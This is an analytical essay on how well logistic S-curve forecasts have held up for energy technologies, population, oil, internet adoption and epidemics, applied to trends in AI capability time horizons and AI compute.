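Neither simple curve describes how countries have built wind and solar power. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, find that growth typically accelerates only until the technology supplies about 3% of a country's electricity. After that, its share grows fairly steadily, by around 0.7 percentage points a year, with spurts and lulls. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve during a lull will mistake the lull for the final slowdown before the ceiling. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, wind or solar growth peaked, slowed, and then rose above its first peak.

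In their hindcasts, measures of these growth phases did better than both fitted S-curve parameters and year-on-year trends, so projecting recent growth is not a safe substitute for the logistic.

### Why fitted ceilings rise as data arrive

Marketing researchers have studied the low forecasts in more detail. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, worked mainly with the Bass model. In that model yearly sales depend on the number of people N who have already bought, the ceiling m, a rate p at which people decide for themselves and a rate q at which they copy others:

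sales = (p + qN/m)(m − N) = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The last term causes the slowdown. It is tiny while N is far below m, so small errors in recorded sales change the fitted ceiling a lot, as they do with a logistic curve. Suppose m is 1,000, p is 0.01, q is 0.4 and 100 people have bought. The three terms are 10, 39 and −4, so sales are 45 a year. If a forecaster attributes any error to the last term, recorded sales of 43 imply a ceiling of about 670, sales of 47 imply 2,000, and sales of 49 imply no ceiling.

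In these numbers, overestimates of the ceiling miss by more than underestimates, yet the ceilings researchers report tend to be too low. Selection probably explains part of this. When noise leaves a fit without a ceiling, the software fails to converge or the analyst rejects the result as implausible, so the reported fits come disproportionately from data in which chance exaggerated the slowdown. Their estimated ceilings rise as later observations bring growth back towards its true path.

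Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to 12 innovations as the data accumulated. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. When that number rose 10%, the estimated ceiling rose roughly 5% and the estimate of q fell about 10%. Population growth and changes in marketing could cause real drift, so they also simulated data with the ceiling held fixed, and the estimates drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%.

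The bias was worse when the data were noisier, when there were fewer data points, and when the last observation was further below the true ceiling. The researchers also fitted more flexible models, with additional parameters, to six innovations, and the drift became larger.

This bias is larger for a series that is still accelerating, because it is further from its ceiling than the mature products that marketers usually study. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) finds that the downward bias can persist when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that the estimates scatter widely. If Van den Bulte and Lilien's ratio held for a series that grows 2.5-fold a year, as AI chip sales do, a forecaster who refitted the curve every year would raise the estimated ceiling by about 60% each time. Nobody has tested the ratio over such large steps.

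Wagenvoort estimates the bias with a parametric bootstrap and corrects for it. The method simulates many series from the fitted curve, refits a curve to each, and measures how far the new ceilings fall short of the original one. That shortfall is the correction. When Wagenvoort applied the method to electric cars and solar power, the corrected estimates indicated continued growth. But the correction depends on the simulated curve having the right shape. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that Bass estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on how skewed the true curve is, and skew is hard to estimate from early data.

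### When to trust a fitted ceiling

Modis corrects his fits for the low-ceiling bias and still defends the method. Even with the correction, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis attributes this to bad luck and replies that 18% was smaller than the error he should have expected, at 95% confidence, from data with 10% uncertainty per point. This is a fair defense of one forecast, but it is little evidence of the method's overall record, and his 2007 article doesn't report how his thousands of other fits turned out.

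His better argument is that many bad forecasts come from fitting the wrong quantity. He fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. Fitting quarterly revenue suits a company that will last, while fitting cumulative revenue assumes that its revenue will eventually fall to zero. The forecaster has to judge which is right, because the data cannot settle it. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) likewise attributes most misuse of S-curves to interpretation, including treating stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. Forecasters of AI compute face the same choice between the stock of chips and yearly sales.

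Market shares are the easiest case because their ceiling is known. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, divide wind and solar generation by all other generation. If the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, this ratio grows exponentially and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They find this pattern in Germany, the EU, the United States, China and India. China's total generation rose roughly tenfold between 2000 and 2024, so a logistic curve with a constant ceiling would have fit absolute generation poorly, but the ceiling on shares stayed at 100%. They test no forecasts, so their result supports the shape of the curve more than its predictive power.

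Some energy researchers use a threshold when the ceiling is unknown. Jakhmola and colleagues divide the latest observation by the fitted ceiling to get the curve's maturity, a measure from *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021). Below 50%, they treat the technology as still accelerating. At 50% or above, they treat it as past its inflection point and estimate its peak growth, but even then they do not rely on the ceiling itself.

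Peak growth is a more stable quantity. On a logistic curve the largest yearly increase comes at y = L/2, where the growth equation gives

G = k × L/2 × (1 − 1/2) = kL/4

When Jakhmola and colleagues cut off national and global series at different dates, their estimates of L varied widely, while their estimates of G changed relatively little. A fit that overstates L tends to understate k, and the two errors partly cancel in G, which is proportional to the product of L and k. For the world stock of AI chips, G would be the largest net number of chips added in any year. Factory capacity affects that number more directly than it affects the eventual size of the stock.

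Like the one-third rule from the COVID-19 literature, the 50% threshold misleads when the fitted ceiling is too low. In the national data, some countries' estimated maturity rises past 50%, then falls back when growth picks up again. Passing the threshold once is therefore poor evidence that a slowdown will last.

Forecasters can also check a forecast against the completed growth curves of other technologies. *Future capacity growth of energy technologies* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2012) finds a consistent historical relationship between how much a technology's cumulative capacity grows and how long the growth takes. Wagenvoort compiled 120 growth histories and found that they are systematically asymmetric. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which has an additional shape parameter, forecast them better than the logistic. These regularities are encouraging for forecasting with sigmoids,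 but Wagenvoort kept only series covering a complete S-curve, and a forecaster looking at a young technology does not know whether it will complete one.

### Applying the results to AI compute

The telephone test is the least informative about AI compute because Meade and Islam had 20 yearly readings for each fit, whereas OpenAI has disclosed only three year-end figures for its power capacity, as many as a logistic curve has parameters. The 2015 logistic forecast for solar power is a better guide. Jakhmola and colleagues date solar's worldwide take-off to 2010, so the forecaster had only about five years of sustained growth to use, and the forecast was 3.5 times too low eight years later.

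Solar's share of world electricity rose from about 0.15% in 2010 to 5.3% in 2023, an average of 32% a year. AI chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year would match eight years of that growth in a little under two and a half years. If forecasting errors scale with growth rather than elapsed time, a logistic fit to AI compute could be too low by a factor of three within about that period. None of these studies tested that assumption, but it seems more reasonable than assuming that a three-year forecast is equally reliable for preprint uploads and AI chips.

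PROLONG's method of learning from front-runners can't be used for AI compute either, because it needs some countries where growth has already stopped accelerating, and no country has finished building up its AI chips.

These results apply most directly to the world stock of AI compute, which, like solar capacity, depends on the decisions of many buyers. One developer's stock and the largest single training run depend on a few decisions by a few companies, so pooled histories of telephones or power stations are a poor guide to them. A single large contract could make any curve fitted to either one obsolete.

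The wind and solar hindcasts suggest using the logistic fit as a low forecast for the world stock and the exponential as a high one. The actual figure fell between them both times, but the range was wide, 2.6-fold for wind and eightfold for solar. Better methods also give wide ranges. Wagenvoort's Bayesian forecast draws on the 120 histories, and he reports that it is well calibrated. Its median for solar output in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470, a 36-fold range. The interval for wind, whose worldwide growth has already passed a detectable inflection point, is only 4 to 17.

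Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, list AI among the technologies for which such forecasts are vital. AI compute is accelerating, as solar is, so a realistic interval for its eventual level probably resembles solar's more than wind's. A forecast that gives a single fitted ceiling, or a ceiling plus or minus 20%, would need strong evidence beyond the fitted curve.

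## Single logistic forecasts checked against what happened

Single forecasts that are old enough to check can help explain why a particular ceiling was wrong, because the forecaster usually recorded why growth was supposed to stop. Averages over many series cannot explain this. The best-known cases include pure logistic fits, an oil forecast that started as a hand-drawn curve, and solar outlooks that used no fitted curve. In each case, the forecaster claimed that growth would turn at a particular time or level.

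### The population of the United States

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve had a ceiling of 197.27 million people and an inflection point in 1914, four years after the last census they used. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940), Pearl, Reed and Kish compared the forecast with three later census counts and extended it to 2100. The table below compares some of the forecast values with the counts in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*.

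| Year | Forecast (millions) | Count (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.7 | +3.5% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11.2% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17.4% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34.4% |

The forecast was excellent for 40 years, then failed quickly, and the population passed the supposed limit in the late 1960s. The population grew by only 65% over those 40 years, which makes the forecast's success less impressive. AI chip sales, at 2.5-fold a year, grow that much in under seven months.

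The researchers noticed the gap in 1940 and refitted the curve to all 16 censuses, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The new curve fit the historical counts more closely, with a typical deviation of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million, but its 1950 forecast of 143.8 million was less accurate than the old one. By Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb, the new ceiling should have been right to within 20%, because the 1940 count was 71% of that ceiling and census errors are far below 10%. The population in 2000 was 53% above the ceiling. The rule assumes logistic growth, but the American population had stopped following a logistic curve. Growth of 7% in the 1930s pulled the new ceiling down, but the population grew by 18% in the 1950s.

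*Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints long passages of the 1920 paper. Pearl and Reed assumed that a limited area can support a limited number of people, but they had no separate estimate of that number for the United States, so 197 million came entirely from the curve. They also warned that fitting a curve to past counts cannot by itself establish a law of growth.

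Pearl and colleagues also wrote that a population would stay on its curve only if no serious change occurred in the climatic, geological, biological, economic or social conditions of its growth. This condition is reasonable but hard to use, because a forecaster learns that conditions have changed only when the forecast starts to miss. In 1940 they wrote that they would have to wait for the 1950 count to know whether the gap was a passing fluctuation. According to Texas A&M, a logistic fitted to all the censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than double the original ceiling.

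### Oil production

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, based his ceiling for US oil production on geologists' estimates of the total that would ever be produced, not on production figures. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he reasoned that the output of a finite resource must begin and end at zero, and that the area under the curve of yearly output must equal the total ever produced. He started with 110 billion barrels on land, raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion offshore.

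Producers had extracted 52.5 billion of these 150 billion barrels. The halfway mark was 22.5 billion barrels away, a little over nine years of output at the 1955 rate, and Hubbert put the peak at about 1965. When he added another 50 billion barrels in case the estimate was too low, the peak moved only to about 1970. A small shift like this follows from the algebra of the logistic curve.

If cumulative production follows a logistic curve, yearly production follows a symmetric bell curve that peaks when half the total has been produced. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, notes that Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and did not formally adopt the logistic equation until 1982.

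| | Hubbert's forecast in 1956 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US peak | 1965, or 1970 with the higher total | 1970, but output passed that level in 2018 |
| US output in 1970 | 3 billion barrels (higher total) | 3.5 billion barrels |
| US oil ever produced | 150 or 200 billion barrels | 239 billion barrels by 2021, and rising |
| World peak | about 2000 | no peak then; 34 billion barrels in 2018, up from 21.7 billion in 1977 |

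The 3 billion figure comes from Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*.

US oil output fell from 1970 to 2008, when it reached 1.8 billion barrels, and Hubbert became famous for predicting the decline. Then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing let producers extract oil from shale. Deming calculates that output in 2019, at 4.5 billion barrels, was more than six times the level on Hubbert's higher curve.

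Hubbert's reserve figures covered oil "producible by methods now in use", and he knew those methods recovered only about a third of the oil underground. He argued that better recovery would come too slowly to change the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years and would mainly soften the decline afterwards. Recovery did improve too slowly to change the date, but new methods eventually produced a higher peak.

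Hubbert would have predicted the date of the peak less accurately with a better estimate of total US oil. The US Interior Department considered 300 billion barrels reasonable in 1956, which now looks closer to the truth than 150 or 200 billion. The country was still almost 100 billion barrels short of producing half of that, which would have put the peak around 1980. The 200 billion figure was too low for the country's total, but it was apparently about right for the oil that the industry of the 1950s and 1960s could reach.

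Oil production in Illinois peaked early in the twentieth century, declined for about 25 years, and then rose to a second peak roughly four times as high after prospectors began using the seismograph in 1937. Hubbert described this history and expected a third cycle in Illinois, yet he drew a single curve for the whole country. Deming considers this the theory's original flaw and attributes Hubbert's pessimism partly to politics. The 1956 paper gives no reason why the nation would behave like Ohio, where production then appeared to have peaked for good, rather than like Illinois.

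Forecasts of a world oil peak have a worse record. Hubbert based his on a total of 1,250 billion barrels. In 1977 President Carter said that world output could probably rise for another six or eight years, and in 1998 the geologists Campbell and Laherrère expected a peak shortly after 2000. Sandberg and colleagues plotted many such predictions, some of which did not use sigmoids, and found that they had failed fairly consistently. The forecasters were right that oil is finite and that extraction must eventually become too expensive, but that did little to help them predict the date.

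A bell curve can also fit production data when depletion didn't cause the decline. Pennsylvania's anthracite production closely followed a symmetric bell curve, but output fell because buyers moved to other fuels, and plenty of coal remains in the ground.

### Airspeed and stacked S-curves

Shale oil is an example of stacked S-curves, where a new technology starts growing as an old one nears its limit. The airspeed record is a simpler example because speed is a single number and the technologies are distinct. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on misread growth curves, describes three or four generations of aircraft engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it neared its physical limit, then replaced it. The last, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough economic reason to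 develop something faster.

A propeller engineer could have calculated the limit of propeller aircraft correctly and still have greatly underestimated the limit for aircraft in general. This mistake is hard to detect from the data. Suppose two technologies each add 100 units, and the second is 3% complete when the first is 90% complete, which Modis considers the ideal moment for a successor to start. The total is then 93, with only 3 from the second technology, so a forecaster would expect the total to level off near 100 when it will eventually reach 200.

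Some futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, conclude that such steps can continue indefinitely. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that the steps lie along a larger S-curve, which also levels off. He suggests using the lengths of the steps to estimate how far along the larger curve is, since steps should be longest in the middle. In his table, a step that lasts 41% as long as the longest one occurs when the larger curve is either 20% or 80% complete. To tell which, a forecaster has to know whether the longest step has already happened, which is close to knowing the answer. In the airspeed case, the larger curve ended partly for financial reasons, so the lengths of earlier engine generations would have been poor evidence of the level at which it flattened.

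### Internet users

Forecasts of internet use allow a direct comparison between a fitted ceiling and a known one. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, put internet users at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. Growth was slowing in all three, and he concluded that the boom years were over and predicted no significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades. His 2012 chapter gave fitted ceilings of 72% for the United States, about 67% for the European Union, and 33% for the rest of the world, to be reached in ten years. He expected the 33% ceiling to be temporary, with about a decade of slow growth while poorer countries built infrastructure, followed by a new S-curve.

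*On the future of the Internet and everything* (2014), by the business-analysis site Asymco, used the whole world population as the ceiling for internet users. Asymco found that the ratio of users to non-users had grown at a steady rate since users passed 9% of the population, as it would on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Users were 35% of the population at the end of 2012, and Asymco forecast an inflection point, at 50%, in 2016 and saturation between 2030 and 2035. A logistic curve through the 2012 and 2016 points reaches about 68% in 2020 and 83% in 2025.

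| | Ceiling | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, United States | 72%, fitted | 72%, already reached | 81% in 2012 |
| Modis, outside the US and EU | 33%, fitted | 33% after ten years | at least 55% in 2020 |
| Asymco, world, 2020 | 100%, known | about 68% | 60% |
| Asymco, world, 2025 | 100%, known | about 83% | 74% |

The world figures are from *Statistics*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The "at least 55%" is calculated from them. The United States and the European Union have about a tenth of the world's people, so even if everyone there was online in 2020, more than half of everyone else must have been online too.

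The known ceiling worked much better for the world as a whole, although Asymco's curve was still 12 or 13% too high. Population is only an outer limit, and low incomes and poor infrastructure slow growth well before everyone is online, which is probably one reason for the error. In 2025, 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet but only 23% in low-income countries, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025).

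Modis's fitted ceiling was about 11% too low by 2012 in the United States, where use was well past its midpoint, but at least 40% too low in the rest of the world, where growth had barely begun.

*Anticipating Internet Diffusion* reports an earlier test, on the number of computers connected to the internet in the United States. Average errors for 1995 to 1997 were 47% for a logistic curve, 35% for a Gompertz curve, which is also a sigmoid, and 14% for an exponential. The Web and easy-to-use browsers had appeared only a few years before and gave people new reasons to connect, which the earlier data did not reflect.

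Some ceilings are more certain than the number of possible internet users. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* sets its ceiling at the size of the existing car fleet and estimates that most cars in Europe will be electric by about 2031. That date could be wrong, because sales could slow or the fleet could change in size. But at the beginning of 2022, when electric cars were 2.3% of Europe's fleet, a forecaster could be fairly sure without any curve fitting that the ceiling was about 43 times that level.

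### Epidemics

Sigmoid forecasts of COVID-19 went wrong much faster, within months. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a cumulative total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By the time they wrote in 2021, the number of cases was already at least ten times as high. They also describe a data scientist whose curve for US cases in April 2020 fitted very well at first and then stopped fitting.

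Sigmoid fits to the Chinese outbreaks worked well, but researchers made them after cases had already levelled off. Elsewhere, the slowdown in the spring of 2020 came largely from restrictions and caution. Most people could still catch the disease, and cases rose again when restrictions eased. The forecasters had an upper limit that did not depend on the curve, the number of people not yet infected, but it was too far above the fitted ceiling to constrain it.

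A forecast of AIDS deaths turned out much better. Modis fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths as a share of all US deaths, using data up to 1988, when many people feared an uncontrolled epidemic. His curve levelled off at 2.3%, with growth almost complete by 1994, and the data up to 1995 followed it closely. He had no independent evidence for that ceiling, so his success counts against a simple rule that fitted ceilings always fail. It probably helped that his data ended near the middle of the rise. His explanation, that American society regulates its causes of death through subconscious collective concern, is speculative and does not imply a particular ceiling. A logistic curve also cannot represent the later fall in the death rate, which better medicines brought about. The input data were uncertain too. Ten years later, Modis found that the authorities had restated some of his old figures by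 as much as 80%.

### Solar outlooks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) made a similar error without fitting a logistic curve. Successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook* projected that yearly solar installations would level off or even fall slightly, according to Astral Codex Ten, which draws on a chart by A.E. Hoekstra. Installations kept growing, and the next edition projected another levelling-off from the higher level.

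If yearly installations stay constant, the total stops accelerating. Each edition therefore placed the inflection point roughly at its own publication date, as early logistic fits also tend to do. The essay describes the same pattern in United Nations projections of birth rates. Birth rates fell steadily in many countries, but each new projection assumed that the decline was about to slow.

The IEA can reply that it publishes scenarios, not forecasts. Its electric-car projections, for example, assume either governments' stated policies or their announced pledges. A scenario with fixed policies is legitimate, but many readers use it as a baseline, and one that is too low in edition after edition is a poor basis for planning.

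Astral Codex Ten proposes that people who do not understand the process behind a trend should by default expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the simplest version, a trend that is T years old has a probability of x/(T + x) of ending within the next x years. A ten-year-old trend then has about a 9% chance of ending within a year, yet the solar outlooks made such an ending their central projection. In 1956, the same default would have given Hubbert's peak only about a 13% chance of arriving by 1970, since Americans had been producing oil for 97 years. Hubbert did better than the default because he knew something about how much oil remained.

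### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

This list may be somewhat unfair to logistic forecasting, because spectacular failures get written about more than forecasts that were correct or only slightly off. Both the Sandberg paper and the Astral Codex Ten essay are meant as warnings, and their examples were chosen accordingly.

Some logistic forecasts are remembered as successes. The Mathematical Association of America recounts that the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst used early census data in 1840 to predict the US population of 1940 with an error of less than 1%. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up* adds that his estimates of population limits were no better than Pearl and Reed's, so an accurate forecast for one date did not mean that the ceiling was right. For almost 40 years, Hubbert's success was better known than his failure. The US National Academy of Sciences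 called his theory a "mathematical proof" in a tribute after his death, and the Carter administration based energy policy on the premise that oil was running out.

Neither kind of memory can provide an error rate, because that would require a list of every forecast, including the forgotten ones, and no such list exists. The cases are also not independent, since the dozens of failed predictions of when world oil production would peak largely repeat one idea.

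Whether a forecast looks accurate also depends on when it is checked. Pearl and Reed's forecast looked accurate in 1930 and wrong in 1970, and Hubbert's US forecast looked right in 2008 and wrong in 2019. Tests whose series and dates were chosen in advance, such as those on telephones and on wind and solar power, are the proper source of error rates. The individual cases help explain how a predicted ceiling turns out to be wrong.

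### What the forecasters knew about the limit

The most reliable ceilings were counts of existing people or things. Asymco knew the number of possible internet users before drawing its curve, and the electric-car researchers knew the size of the car fleet. They could still misjudge the speed of adoption, but they could not be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of five.

Hubbert's limit was a physical estimate that depended on the methods of his time. His forecast of the peak date was good 14 years ahead, when drillers still used broadly the same methods, but his total proved wrong after those methods changed. The ramjet's limit is also a physical estimate, and it has lasted because nobody paid for a successor. High oil prices can fund new drilling methods, so a forecaster who uses a physical limit has to ask whether scarcity would give somebody a reason to raise that limit.

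Pearl and Reed, the COVID-19 forecasters, and Modis, in his internet forecast, estimated their ceilings only by fitting the curve. Their forecasts held only as long as the conditions reflected in the data, which was about four decades for the American population and a few months for COVID-19. The AIDS forecast is the exception, and nothing known in 1988 would have distinguished it from the others. The solar outlooks had no fitted limit, only the assumption that installations could not keep rising as they had.

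By this comparison, a ceiling on AI compute based on chipmaking capacity is most like Hubbert's estimate of oil reserves. It is much better than a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve, and it may well predict the timing of a slowdown correctly over a few years. But manufacturers can add capacity, so the forecaster also needs to estimate how quickly they will.

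## Curves fitted to AI trends and what later data showed

Like the COVID-19 forecasts, the best-known sigmoid fitted to AI data had a ceiling that came only from the fitted curve. It describes what AI models can do, not how much computing power exists. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

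### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data supported a plateau just as well. They took the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art at release, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted

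h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's horizon, d is its release date and σ is the standard logistic function, so γ corresponds to the ceiling L. The fitted parameters minimise the mean squared error in h, not in its logarithm. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. If h is in minutes, as the size of the errors suggests, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

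The researchers wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. Their conclusion was bolder, describing the growth in capabilities as "plateauing or possibly linear".

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling on the inflection date, so doubling METR's measurements from around that date gives an approximate ceiling. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of roughly 3.4 hours.

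| Model | METR published | Time horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | about 12 |

The four figures come, in order, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR published the Opus 4.5 result, which was already above the sigmoid's ceiling, seven weeks before the date on the sigmoid paper. Adding that model without refitting the curve raises the sigmoid's mean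 squared error from 27 to more than 400.

The comparison needs a correction because METR changed its task suite in January 2026. According to METR (2026), the change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6's horizon is still more than twice that. The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, but even its lower end is well above the corrected ceiling.

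In late 2025, a stricter measure gave some support to a plateau, though Ge and colleagues did not use it. The horizon at 80% success was 20 minutes for o3, 25 for GPT-5 and 27 for Opus 4.5, a rise of about a third, while the 50% horizon tripled. METR considers the long-run trends in the two measures very similar.

### Why the better fit forecast worse

The sigmoid scored better partly because the researchers measured errors in minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so a curve that predicts 8 adds 16 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10% adds 188. The ranking of the curves therefore depends mostly on the few most recent models. On a logarithmic scale, which METR used, the error on GPT-4 would count about 50 times as much as the error on GPT-5.

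METR fitted its exponential by minimising logarithmic error, so a different exponential could achieve a raw-scale error below 340. The sigmoid also has three parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models fitted in different ways is unfair.

The recent models, from o1-preview in September 2024 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also happened to lie close to a straight line on the raw scale. A logistic curve is nearly straight only around its inflection point, so the fitting program placed the inflection point within that stretch. Fits to simulated epidemics show the same drift towards the present. The straight stretch contained almost no information about a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the same reason for not fitting logistic curves: when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences can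 produce "wildly different asymptotes". An earlier sigmoid fit by METR had put the inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a language model's horizon is the product of its base ability and the boost it gets from training to reason step by step. Each part follows its own sigmoid. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Growth can look exponential as long as a new component starts growing quickly whenever an old one levels off, much as successive aircraft engines kept the airspeed record rising. They concluded that progress would plateau without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

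This model is easier to defend because it includes a reason for the slowdown and leaves forecasts of breakthroughs to people who know the field. Its forecast matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, but by November the observed trend had not. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Four months is a short test, and a new component, which the model allows for, could have arrived in that time. But because a new breakthrough can always explain a missed slowdown, the model is hard to refute, and planners cannot use it to predict when growth will slow.

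METR's original exponential forecast was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months gives 10 to 16 hours by November 2026, depending on which task suite supplies the starting point. The reported figure is around 40 hours, roughly three to four times the exponential forecast and eight to twelve times the sigmoid forecast.

### What the time horizon can and cannot show

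Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating this relation from the data. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

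They do not dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons, but their finding means that a bend in a fitted curve can come from the measuring scale as well as from the technology. As models crossed the flat region, their measured horizons would grow rapidly for a modest gain in ability, and slower growth afterwards could look like the start of a plateau.

METR warns that the measure is also unreliable above 16 hours with the task suite it used until this autumn. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain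 weaker at work that needs judgment. METR staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Exponential improvement on checkable tasks is therefore compatible with much slower progress elsewhere.

A model's horizon does not measure compute. It depends on training methods, data and the software around the model as well as on chips, so it could keep rising after chip production levelled off, or stall while production grew. The episode is evidence about the forecasting method, because a three-parameter curve fitted to 15 points gave an excellent fit but a ceiling that the next model's result contradicted. Forecasts of compute have a separate record, and most of them used exponentials.

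### The largest training runs

In its widely read 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth rate of about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated that at this pace a single training run would cost as much as US annual GDP within a few years.

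Those who said OpenAI's trend of 11.5-fold growth a year could not last were right. A 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Over the six years since 2020, the difference between 11.5-fold and fivefold growth compounds to a factor of about 150, so an extrapolation of OpenAI's trend would now be far too high.

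The cost argument implied that one growth rate would end, but compute kept growing. At fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 15,000-fold in those six years. A forecaster who had turned the warnings into a logistic curve with a ceiling near the 2022 level would have made a worse error than OpenAI's extrapolators, in the opposite direction. Spending did have a limit, but it was much further away than the steepest trend suggested, partly because AI companies raised far more money.

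Growth may have slowed recently. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports New York Times estimates that training took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra's figure is about double Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. If compute had grown fivefold per year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. But Astra may not be the largest run of 2026.

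The fitted growth rate also depends on which models are included. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship models grew about ninefold a year from GPT-1 to Astra, nearly twice as fast as the frontier has grown since 2020, because GPT-1 was small even for its time. Someone fitting a curve to the GPT series alone would have mistaken OpenAI's catching up with the frontier for industry growth.

### The world stock of AI compute

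To estimate growth in world AI computing capacity, Epoch AI fitted an exponential to the H100-equivalents that chip designers sold each quarter. It found growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The early data cover only Nvidia and, from late 2022, Google. Other designers enter in 2024, which exaggerates growth, but Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because they made less than 10% of the total when they were added.

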